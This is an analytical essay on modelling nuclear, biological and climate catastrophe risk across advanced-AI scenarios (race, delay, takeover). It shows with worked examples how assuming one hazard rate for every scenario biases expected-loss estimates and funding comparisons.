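# Scenario-dependent hazard rates in models of nuclear, biological and climate risk under advanced AI

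## Hazard rates, AI scenarios and the assumption that links them

An AI-conditioned risk model estimates the value of preventing a nuclear, biological or climate catastrophe, given the different ways advanced AI might develop. The modeller lists several AI scenarios, assigns each a probability, estimates the danger and the stakes in each, and takes the probability-weighted average. Funders and researchers want such a model because they have to choose between work such as pathogen surveillance, arms control and AI safety, and the value of pathogen surveillance depends on how long the world stays roughly as it is now.

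Modellers often give nuclear war or an engineered pandemic the same yearly probability in every AI scenario. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that war is as likely when great powers are racing to build advanced AI as when the technology has stalled.

### From a yearly rate to a cumulative probability

A hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. If the rate is a constant h, the probability of getting through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)^T, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − h)^T. This is close to hT when hT is small, but falls further below it as hT grows. For example, a hazard rate of 1% a year gives a 63% probability of at least one catastrophe over a century, not 100%.

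Economists usually write the same thing in continuous time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the rate vary over time and sum it to get a "cumulative risk" X, so that the chance of survival is e^(−X). In an example from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. (Gan's catastrophe is loss of control over AI, but the arithmetic is the same for a war.) Risk managers use "hazard" differently. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), it means a potential source of harm, so the warhead or the virus would be the hazard, and the term would not include probability.

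A short forum post on AI timing and nuclear work applies the formula to an assumed 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear conflict. If transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear conflict before it arrives is 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 7%. The post concludes that a shorter wait for AI makes direct work on nuclear risk less important, and that the same holds for asteroids and engineered pandemics, because each has less time to do damage.

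Both results use a yearly rate of 0.5% and differ only in the number of years. But a world 15 years from transformative AI probably differs from a world 50 years away in other ways too. If the yearly rate in the 15-year world were about 1.7%, the cumulative risk would again be 22%, and the argument for caring less about nuclear war would no longer hold.

The author cautioned that the sum treats the risk in each year as independent of the risk in other years, and that its dates for AI's arrival assume no nuclear conflict interferes. A colleague questioned ending the calculation at the AI transition, the period in which AI becomes able to do most work that matters to security and the economy. This cut-off assumes that what happened before the transition no longer matters afterwards. The colleague thought this at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true.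 Countries, religions and political systems outlived the Industrial Revolution, and people who had campaigned for democracy or against slavery before it influenced what followed, probably in ways they could have foreseen. If the colleague is right, the exposure time (the number of years during which a given hazard rate applies) still ends at the transition, but some of the benefit of having avoided a war comes later, and a modeller has to account for it.

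### The scenarios and what the model does with them

An AI scenario is one of a set of mutually exclusive courses that the development of advanced AI could take, each with a probability. Call the probability of scenario s p_s, its hazard rate h_s and its exposure time T_s. Each scenario also has a conditional value V_s, which is how much it is worth to avoid the catastrophe given that this scenario is the actual one. Work that removes a fraction f of the cumulative risk in every scenario is then worth

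f × Σ p_s × [1 − (1 − h_s)^(T_s)] × V_s,

summed over the scenarios. The independence assumption consists in deleting one subscript: a single h takes the place of every h_s. The forum calculation is a model of this kind with two scenarios, two exposure times and one rate.

The analysis below relies mainly on three scenarios. In a race world, companies and states compete to build advanced AI quickly, and humans keep control of it. This can happen even if nobody is reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds a critical market size above which they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

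In a delay world, advanced AI arrives much later. The best-known blueprint is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the timetable as an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040, with inspectors who count chips and audit data centres. Delay can also happen without an agreement. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. A verified treaty and a technical plateau seem unlikely to leave relations between Washington and Beijing in the same state, so a single rate of nuclear war may not fit all delay scenarios.

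A delay also may not last. In Gan's illustrative example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the country that is behind could secretly catch up to the frozen frontier more quickly as the pause goes on. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months by month 24. This leaves less time to respond, and voluntary cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, still well short of five years. These numbers depend on assumed national payoffs and are not reliable, but the mechanism is plausible, so a delay scenario can turn back into a race.

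A takeover world is one in which misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) ends up in control, by any path. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, belongs here; Semafor summarizes its forecast as humanity not surviving if AI progress goes unchecked. In the model, this world differs from the others mainly in V_s. Someone who counts only the long-run future may put the value of preventing a nuclear war close to zero in a takeover world, since humans lose that future anyway, but someone who counts the people the war would kill before the takeover will not.

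### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

The formula 1 − (1 − h)^T suits state risks but not transition risks, a distinction that the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. The entry gives the example of asteroids, where an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect them. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new condition. Humanity faces it once, and a slower transition does not generally increase it.

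Delay therefore affects the two kinds of risk differently. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a transition risk and guesses that each extra year of safety research would lower it by about one percentage point. He compares this with the state risks that accumulate during a delay: nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, he puts their combined risk at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the reduction from a year of safety research. He concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

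That conclusion assumes that the 0.003% holds for a thousand years and in whatever kind of world produces the delay. The first assumption is a strong one, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show. If technology stops at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays there permanently and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they object to studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Where a risky technology already exists, further development can also lower risk, by bringing protective technology sooner or by making societies rich enough to pay for safety.

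Nuclear war is the clearest state risk among the catastrophes covered by an AI-conditioned model, because the warheads are there every year, though the danger they pose varies with politics. McAleese also classes climate change as a state risk. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. He counts synthetic biology as a step risk because the danger arrives with the technology, but once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the risk accumulates from year to year like any other state risk. A modeller may therefore need the biological hazard rate to jump at some point in the scenario and stay higher, and the date of the jump could well depend on AI.

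### Three assumptions called independence

Modellers who say they treat the risks as independent can mean any of three things, and a model can be right about one and wrong about another.

The independence assumption at issue here is that a hazard has the same rate in every AI scenario. There are reasons to doubt this for both nuclear and biological risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of great-power conflict, and that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors. Both effects depend on what AI can do and who has it, which are the features that distinguish the scenarios. The paper argues for the direction of these effects but does not estimate any rates.

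The formula with a single h assumes the same rate in every year. If the rate changes, the modeller multiplies the yearly survival chances, (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a rate that first rises, as dangerous technologies arrive, and then falls, as a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world that transformative AI runs without mitigating existential risks. In that model, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption raises the hazard by the same amount every year.

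Independence between years can also fail when the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is either 0.1% or 0.9%, with even odds. The average is 0.5%, as in the forum calculation, but the chance of a conflict within 50 years is 20.6%, rather than the 22.2% implied by a known rate of 0.5%, because each year without conflict is some evidence for the lower rate.

A hazard rate can vary over time without depending on the scenario. A modeller can draw an elaborate curve for the rate from now to 2100 and still assume independence by using the same curve in the race world and the delay world. A modeller can also drop that assumption and keep the rates constant over time, by giving each world a different flat rate.

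McAleese uses Ord's estimates for this century of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for a group of other human-made dangers. McAleese combines them into about 8%, "assuming these risks are independent", which means that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another. Ord doubts that the risks are independent. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk, and said that climate change matters more for how it worsens other risks than for its direct threat. McAleese also notes that a war could wreck cooperation between states and so raise the risk from AI.

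Such links operate within a scenario, and a model can include them while still using the same starting rate in every scenario. However, a catastrophe may also determine which AI scenario occurs, as well as being affected by it. A great-power war in 2032, for example, would probably end any agreed pause or stop AI development altogether.

### Existential and global catastrophes

A hazard rate is meaningful only if the modeller specifies which event it refers to. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. A global catastrophe can be far smaller. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm and treats existential risk as a subset. The XPT, a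 forecasting tournament on existential risk, set the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity, today more than 800 million people. Two forecasters could therefore both use the word "catastrophe" for death tolls that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The gap in the rates is just as wide. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, and gives the same figure for climate change. Spread evenly, that is 0.001% a year, 500 times lower than the 0.5% for nuclear conflict in the forum calculation. The two numbers are compatible because most nuclear conflicts would leave humanity's long-term potential intact, but substituting one for the other would change a model's result more than any choice of AI scenario could. Ord adds that each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential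 risk estimates*, a generally admiring review, calls even that too confident and suggests that the uncertainty may span orders of magnitude.

Most available forecasts concern global catastrophes rather than existential ones. To derive an existential rate from them, the modeller has to multiply by the probability that a global catastrophe becomes existential, and there is little evidence for estimating that probability. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the XPT's catastrophe forecasts as a bound on the chance that a disaster ends what it calls the current epistemic regime, roughly the period in which present expectations still hold. The yearly chance of staying in the regime is 99.85% using the forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and 99.3% using those of domain experts. Over 50 years, these compound to 93% and 70%.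 The paper suggests that the death of a tenth of humanity would probably not change civilisation's course permanently, so a rate based on such events is too high for this purpose. The size of the overestimate may depend on the AI scenario, since a state that is weak, or at war over AI, is less able to rebuild.

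## How large the error is and which way it points

A modeller who gives every AI scenario the same hazard rate can still get the right answer, even if the true rates differ a lot. It depends on whether the high rates fall in the scenarios with the most at stake. To see why, write the expected loss from a catastrophe in continuous time:

L = Σ p_s × V_s × (1 − e^(−h_s T_s)),

where p, V, h and T again stand for a scenario's probability, conditional value, hazard rate and exposure time. This is the earlier formula with f = 1, so L is the value of removing the risk entirely in every scenario. The exponential gives nearly the same numbers as yearly compounding when rates are low. A rate of 0.6% a year for 20 years comes to 11.31% with the exponential and 11.34% with yearly compounding.

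### The covariance term

For small risks, the loss in a scenario is roughly its hazard rate times its exposure time times its conditional value. The expected loss is then E[hTV], where E stands for the probability-weighted average over scenarios. A modeller with only one rate instead multiplies the average rate, E[h], by the average of the other two factors, E[TV]. The definition of covariance connects the two results:

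E[hTV] = E[h] × E[TV] + Cov(h, TV).

The single-rate model leaves out the last term, the covariance. TV is large in long scenarios where much could be lost, so an extra 0.1% of yearly hazard does the most damage there. If these scenarios also have above-average hazard rates, the covariance is positive and the single-rate model understates the loss. If hazard rates are instead higher in short scenarios, or in those where avoiding the catastrophe is worth little, the covariance is negative and the model overstates the loss.

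This assumes that the modeller's single rate is the correct average over the scenarios. A rate taken from a study of the Cold War, or from forecasters who had no AI scenario in mind, may be the wrong average, and that error is in addition to the covariance term.

### Three scenarios with the same average rate

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. The race world has a probability of 0.4 and an exposure time of 5 years, the delay world has a probability of 0.4 and an exposure time of 20 years, and the takeover world has a probability of 0.2 and an exposure time of 5 years. The conditional value is 1 in the race and delay worlds and 0 in the takeover world. The zero is a simplification that suits someone who values only the long-run future.

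With a uniform rate of 0.6% a year, the cumulative risk is 2.96% in the race world and 11.3% in the delay world. Multiplying each by 0.4 and adding the results gives an expected loss of 0.057. The table compares this loss with those from two other sets of rates that also average 0.6%.

| Hazard rate (race / delay / takeover) | Loss in race world | Loss in delay world | Expected loss | Share in delay world |
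|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% / 0.6% / 0.6% | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 79% |
| 0.8% / 0.2% / 1.0% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 50% |
| 0.3% / 0.9% / 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 92% |

The middle row, where the uniform rate overstates the loss by 82%, could describe nuclear war if competition over AI makes a crisis more likely and a delay comes from a treaty that both sides trust. The bottom row, where the uniform rate understates the loss by 21%, could describe engineered pandemics if the tools for making pathogens keep spreading during a long delay and defences do not improve.

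The covariance term accounts for most of this. E[TV] is 10 (0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 20), so the single-rate approximation is 0.006 × 10 = 0.060. Adding the covariance term, which is −0.028 for the middle row and +0.018 for the bottom row, gives 0.032 and 0.078. The exact losses in the table are a little lower because 1 − e^(−hT) is less than hT, especially in the bottom row, where the delay world has a cumulative risk of 16%.

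An error of this size can change a funding decision. Suppose a project removes 1% of the risk in every scenario, and the same money would buy 0.0005 units of value elsewhere. The project is worth 0.00057 units with the uniform rate and 0.00072 with the bottom row's rates, so it is the better use of the money in both cases. With the middle row's rates it is worth 0.00031, so the money should go elsewhere.

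A funder can also use the share of the loss that falls in the delay world to decide which future to prepare for. Under the uniform rate, that share is nearly four fifths, which favours work that produces benefits over decades. Under the middle row's rates, half of the loss falls in the five years of the race world, and a project that needs ten years to show results would come too late to prevent any of that half.

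A modeller could get the total about right with a single rate by weighting each scenario's rate by p × T × V instead of by p alone, which gives 0.32% for the middle row. Using 0.32% in every scenario gives the correct total loss of 0.031 but attributes 80% of it to the delay world instead of 50%. Calculating this rate also requires the separate rates, so it saves no work.

A single rate also distorts the estimated effect of making a delay more likely. Suppose a campaign for an AI treaty moves 0.1 of probability from the race world to the delay world. With the uniform rate, the expected loss from the non-AI catastrophe rises by 15%, because the delay world is exposed for 15 more years than the race world. With the middle row's rates, the expected loss does not rise, because 5 years at 0.8% and 20 years at 0.2% add up to the same risk. With the bottom row's rates, it rises by 21%. McAleese's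 case for delay could be distorted in the same way.

### How large the term can get

The size of the covariance term, as a share of the single-rate estimate, is

correlation(h, TV) × (spread of h) × (spread of TV),

where spread means the standard deviation divided by the average. The correlation can't go beyond −1 or +1, so the product of the two spreads sets a limit. In the example, TV is 5 in the race world, 20 in the delay world and 0 in the takeover world, which is a spread of 0.84. The middle row's hazard rates have a spread of 0.56, so the term can reach at most 47% of the single-rate estimate.

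The term reaches 47% in the middle row because the hazard rate falls exactly linearly with TV, by 0.04 percentage points per unit. This is the worst case for rates that vary this much. In the bottom row, the correlation is 0.80 and the term is 30%. If the rates had a spread of only 0.1, the term could not exceed about 8%, however they were arranged.

Hazard rates can also differ substantially between scenarios and produce almost no error in the total. If the rate is 0.8% in the race world, 0.55% in the delay world and 0.3% in the takeover world, the average is again 0.6% and the covariance term is zero. The exact loss is 0.057, the same as with a uniform rate. To show that a uniform rate gives a substantially wrong total, a critic therefore has to show both that the hazard rate depends on the AI scenario and that the dangerous scenarios are unusually long or short, or have unusually much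 or little at stake.

The takeover world contributes to the error because its hazard rate goes into the average, but its conditional value is 0, so it adds nothing to the loss. Suppose the race and delay worlds both have a rate of 0.5% and the takeover world has a rate of 1.0%. The average is 0.6%, and a modeller who uses it overstates the loss by 19%, even though the two worlds that contribute to the loss have the same rate. If the modeller also counted deaths before the takeover, and the takeover world's conditional value were therefore 0.5, the overstatement in the middle row of the table would shrink from 82% to 66%.

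### When the stakes vary with the hazard

In the example, conditional value is either 1 or 0. In a fuller model it would vary more, and might well do so together with the hazard rate. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, says Ord notes one such link in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk: some risks may be more likely in worlds with high potential. AI is the obvious example, since it can destroy humanity's potential and also help to fulfil it. A non-AI hazard would follow the same pattern if the technology that makes pathogens easier to build also makes the future richer. The covariance term would then be positive, and a single rate would understate the loss.

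There is also a reason to expect the opposite sign. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends a model by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski. In that model, the expected value of the future is the sum, over all years, of each year's value times the chance of surviving to it. If every year has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, the sum is about v/r. The future is therefore worth less in a dangerous world, where something else will probably end it soon.

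Suppose a safe world and a dangerous world are equally likely, with constant extinction risks of 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and each year of survival is worth 1. The future is then worth about 1,000 in the safe world and 200 in the dangerous one. Hazard times value is 1 in both, so the true average is 1. Multiplying the average hazard, 0.3%, by the average value, 600, gives 1.8, an overstatement of 80%. This case is extreme because each rate continues forever. If the AI transition replaces today's risks with quite different ones, a high rate before the transition is weaker evidence about the value of what comes after.

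Muñoz Morán lets both risk and value change from year to year and calculates the value of reducing risk for one combination of paths at a time, but leaves assigning probabilities to the combinations for later work. The covariance term can be lost at that step. Modellers who finish the whole calculation within each scenario before averaging keep the term, however hazard, exposure time and value are related.

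### Averaging over worlds that differ in danger

Using an average rate causes an error even if every scenario lasts equally long and has equal stakes. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1% or 5%, with even odds, and stays at that level. Over 20 years, the cumulative risk is 18.2% in the safer world and 64.2% in the more dangerous one, an average of 41.2%. Using the average rate of 3% instead gives 45.6%.

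The uniform rate gives a higher figure because cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe, levels off as the rate rises. Raising the more dangerous world's rate from 3% to 5% therefore adds less risk than lowering the safer world's rate from 3% to 1% removes. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a set of differing constant rates with their average always overstates the cumulative risk for a given exposure time.

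The overstatement is roughly ½ × T² × (variance of h) × e^(−E[h]T), or 4.4 percentage points in this example. It shrinks quickly at lower rates. With rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the correct figure over 20 years is 5.76%, while the uniform rate of 0.3% gives 5.83%. For nuclear or biological rates well below 1% a year and exposure times of a decade or two, the covariance term is therefore likely to matter far more than this error. The error becomes serious when some worlds have rates of several percent a year or exposure times reach a century.

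Some modellers summarise a wide spread of possible risks with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high values. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum essay on loss of control over AI, finds a 33.2% chance that the true risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. Its headline figure is the geometric mean, about 1.6%, though the author accepts that people could dispute whether this gives fair betting odds. If the spread describes real possible worlds, 1.6% is too low to be the overall probability of the catastrophe, because the worlds above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%. In the example with yearly rates of 1% and 5%, the geometric mean is 2.24% a year, which gives a 20-year risk of 36.4%. This is further from the correct 41.2% than the 20-year risk from a uniform 3% rate. An expected-loss model needs the ordinary average of the cumulative risks.

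Averaging an input can also understate a risk. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that much of the existential risk from climate change came from the chance that the climate is more sensitive to carbon than expected. When he wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. A modeller who used only the middle of that range would have left out the cases that produced much of the risk. Using an average understates the risk if the risk rises faster as the input increases, and overstates it if the rise slows.

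### What survival reveals about the rate

In the example with rates of 1% and 5%, 20 years without a catastrophe raise the probability of the safer world from 50% to 70%, because 82% of the safer worlds avoid one for that long and only 36% of the more dangerous ones do. The average rate among the surviving worlds is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 5%, or about 2.2%, down from 3%.

Demographers and medical statisticians call such hidden differences in risk "frailty". In a group of patients who look alike, the frailest tend to die first, so the death rate among the rest falls even if nobody's health improves. When each individual's rate is constant, the average rate among survivors falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates. Here the variance starts at 0.0004, so the average falls by 0.04 percentage points in the first year.

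Statisticians often model frailty with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve over positive numbers, because it gives simple formulas. If the rates have average m and variance w, the average rate among survivors after T years is m / (1 + wT/m), and the probability of surviving that long is (1 + wT/m)^(−m²/w). With the example's average and variance, the cumulative risk over 20 years is 41.2%, and the average rate among survivors is then 2.4%. The exact shape of the distribution makes little difference here, which is reassuring because nobody knows the shape for nuclear war.

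These results hold only if the difference between the worlds persists. If a coin toss set the rate at 1% or 5% afresh every year, each year would carry a 3% risk whatever had happened before, and the risk over 20 years would be 45.6%. Statisticians call a process doubly stochastic when its event rate also changes at random, and credit analysts use such processes to model when firms default. The probability of survival is the average of e^(−X), where X is the hazard accumulated along each possible path. Tension between great powers can stay high for years and then ease, so it probably lies between the coin toss and the permanent difference. The cumulative risk would then fall between 41.2% and 45.6%.

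A falling average rate does not mean the world has become safer. Ord draws this distinction in his update on climate change. Cuts in emissions relative to business as usual lowered the risk itself. The narrowing of the likely range of climate sensitivity to between 2.5°C and 4°C instead showed that the risk had been lower all along. The drop from 3% to 2.2% is of this evidential kind. An extreme case comes from assuming that extinction risk per century is constant but could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal likelihood. The estimated risk is then 1/2 for the first century, 1/3 for the second century given survival of the first, and 1/(n + 1) for the nth, although the true risk never changes. (This is Laplace's rule of succession.)

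The survivor effect matters across AI scenarios only while nobody can tell which scenario is the actual one. A modeller who can see in 2035 that a treaty has taken hold and AI development has slowed should use the hazard rate for the delay scenario, and another year of peace does not change that choice. If that rate is itself uncertain, survival is still evidence about it, so the effect continues within the scenario.

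Before the scenario is known, a modeller can run each scenario at its own rate and average the results, or run one combined path whose rate declines because the runs that survive come increasingly from the safer scenarios. Done correctly, the two methods give the same cumulative risk. Using separate rates and also lowering each one over time for this survivor effect would count the effect twice.

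### When several catastrophes threaten the same future

Models usually cover more than one catastrophe, so the value of removing one depends on the others. Ord discusses this in chapter 6 and Appendix D of *The Precipice*, where he measures each risk by its contribution to total existential risk, the chance that any existential catastrophe occurs. *A critique of The Precipice* is sceptical about much of the chapter but calls his mathematics of combined risks very solid and says it reveals some counterintuitive results.

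The total risk depends on whether the individual risks are independent, overlap or exclude each other. For a 10% risk and a 20% risk, the chance that at least one happens is 28% if they are independent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). It is 20% if they overlap completely, so that the smaller one happens only if the larger one does too, and 30% if they can't both happen.

| | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% risk | Gain from removing the 20% risk |
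|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| Complete overlap | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Exclusive | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |

Contributions add up to the total only when the risks are exclusive. This complicates a rule Ord gives for dividing money between risks, which is to spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk when they are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The critique objects that Ord's source states the rule only as a conjecture, and that the risks from engineered pathogens and from AI probably differ a lot in tractability. A further difficulty is that the smaller risk's contribution in the table ranges from 0 to 10 points, depending on how the two risks are related.

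The table's gains for exclusive risks apply only if removing one catastrophe leaves the probability of the other unchanged. This condition fails when two catastrophes exclude each other only because the earlier one prevents the later one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a pandemic ends civilisation before 2030 and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that AI does so by 2050. The total risk is 99%, of which the pandemic accounts for 90 percentage points and AI for 9. Preventing the pandemic would lower the total only to 90%, because AI would then end civilisation in most of the cases where the pandemic would have. The conditional value of 0 in the takeover world is an extreme case of the same problem.

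With independent risks, the gain from removing one is its probability times the chance of surviving the rest. Removing a 1% risk raises the chance of survival by a full percentage point if there are no other risks, but by only 0.01 points if the others have a combined probability of 99%. The relative value of removing either of two independent risks is therefore the ratio of their odds, not of their probabilities. The critique values removing a 1 in 6 risk from AI at about 17,000 times as much as removing a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids. Dividing the odds gives about 20,000.

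Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people take account of this. In their example, two independent catastrophes have survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both by more than raising the 40% to 80% does, because 0.09 × 0.40 is larger than 0.04 × 0.80. The best allocation depends on the ratio of each risk's survival probability to the amount by which a given sum of money would raise it. Each risk worth funding gets an equal share of the budget, plus the amount by which its ratio is below the average or minus the amount by which it is above.

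In Elga and colleagues' first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million between three risks and spread the money more evenly than they should have. They favoured risks that responded well to spending but paid too little attention to how likely humanity was to survive each one. In a simple model fitted to their choices, the weight on survival probability was 0.97, whereas the best allocations required 3.63. The gap was much smaller for responsiveness to spending, at 2.39 against 2.98. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of one project at a time.

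A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the effect has little practical importance. One of the paper's examples has risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a chance of survival below 0.1%. If each risk is at most 10%, adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in that range and pointed out that Ord says the same about risks close to zero. With survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, a small increase in the lower one does 10% more good than the same increase in the higher one. With 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more. So a modeller who uses Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change can ignore the interaction between those two, but should account for a takeover risk of 20% or more.

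These results assume that catastrophes are independent, which Ord himself doubts. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises *The Precipice* and similar work for treating hazards as nearly separate, which makes it seem sensible to ask which risk is biggest. Safeguards may not be independent either. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model of AI risk with four layers of protection and points out that there may be only two, if some layers exist only when others do. If each layer failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail in 1 case in 10,000, but if there were only two, both would fail in 1 case in 100.

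AI scenarios can create this kind of dependence even if the catastrophes have no direct effect on each other. Suppose a safer world and a more dangerous one are equally likely, and nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a yearly rate of 1% in the first and 5% in the second. If the two are independent within each world, each has a 41.2% chance of happening within 20 years. The chance of at least one is 60.1%, compared with 65.4% if they were independent overall, because both tend to happen in the dangerous world. Preventing nuclear war would therefore lower the total by 18.9 percentage points, compared with 24.2 under overall independence. The shared scenario barely affects the total when rates are much lower. With yearly rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the chance of at least one is 11.0%, compared with 11.2% under overall independence.

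## How to find the assumption in published models

Published models rarely state that their non-AI hazard rates are the same in every AI scenario. A reader has to work this out from the equations and inputs. Four steps are usually enough:

1. List every non-AI rate, including any that sit inside another quantity, such as a discount rate or a total risk for the century.
2. Check whether each rate depends on the AI scenario. If the model comes with code or a spreadsheet, change the date or course of AI development and see whether the rate moves.
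3. List what else differs between scenarios: the exposure time T, the conditional value V, and the fraction f of the risk that the work removes.
4. Judge whether the rate is likely to be higher or lower in the scenarios where f × T × V is large. If it is higher there, a single rate understates the value of the work. If it is lower, a single rate overstates it.

The fraction f belongs in the third step because slow work may remove no risk in a short scenario, however high its hazard rate.

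### A delay weighed against fixed yearly risks

McAleese weighs one more year of safety research, which he guesses would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point, against one more year of state risk. The state risks, all from Ord, are 0.1% per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 0.01% each for natural pandemics and for other natural risks. They add up to 0.0032% a year, and none of them depends on the AI scenario.

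For a one-year delay, this hardly matters. A tenfold rise in the nuclear rate would add only 0.009 percentage points of risk, compared with a gain of one percentage point. The margin is smaller for synthetic biology and other future technologies. McAleese's combined 8% for these is about 0.08% a year if spread evenly over the century, or a little under a tenth of the yearly gain.

The cause of the delay therefore matters more for these technologies. McAleese points out that if progress on all risky technologies slowed together, humanity could delay superintelligence without becoming vulnerable to the other technologies. The hazard rate would then be lower in one kind of delay scenario, but his calculations don't include this lower rate. His comparison would make delay look better than it is if AI stalled while synthetic biology kept advancing, and worse than it is if an agreement slowed both.

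His calculation also leaves out his point that war, or just worse relations between major powers, could raise the risk from AI. If so, a year of delay caused by hostility might improve safety by less than one percentage point. This omission could change his result far more than an error in the nuclear rate, because the AI term is much larger.

Dividing a century's risk by 100 also assumes that the yearly rate stays the same after advanced AI arrives. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so he must expect advanced AI to arrive in many possible futures. McAleese thinks an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all the remaining risks. If one did so halfway through the century, the whole 0.1% risk from nuclear war would fall in the first 50 years, at twice the yearly rate McAleese uses. Because Ord's 10% allows for the safety work he expects people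 to do, McAleese starts his AI estimate from 50%, his own guess for a superintelligence built in 2022. He makes no similar correction for the other risks.

### A rate that falls over time but not across scenarios

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending on AGI safety with spending on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that digest natural gas. These foods could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. The paper's Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random from a range, thousands of times, to produce a range of results.

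One version draws partly on a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. The other version uses Sandberg's own estimates. The table applies the first two steps of the audit to the average inputs.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% | Nowhere |
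| Sudden 10% loss of world food production, per year | 3% | 0.9% | Nowhere |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 | AGI would end the period early |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% | The survey mentions a war's effect on the values put into AGI |

The nuclear rate changes during the model run, but only because of the survivor effect. In Sandberg's version it starts at 1/143, or 0.7%, after 77 years without a nuclear war, and falls to 1/(143 + n) after n more years of peace. The rate follows the same path whether AI arrives in ten years or never.

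The survey version counts only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack. Denkenberger and colleagues left out deliberate first strikes and wars involving China to avoid overstating their case. That choice is cautious for estimating today's risk, but an AI race between the United States and China would probably affect the omitted wars most.

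In Sandberg's version, the first money spent on resilient foods is about 100 times as cost-effective as money for AGI safety, and the 100 millionth dollar is 3 to 4 times as cost-effective. Nearly all of the benefit comes from nuclear war. Suppose that in a race world AGI makes the preparation useless after 10 years instead of 75. If the benefit is proportional to the war rate times the useful period, and the cost-effectiveness of AGI safety stays the same, the two ratios fall to about 13 and 0.5. The first money is still better spent on food, but the 100 millionth dollar is better spent on AGI safety unless war is at least twice as likely per year in the race world.

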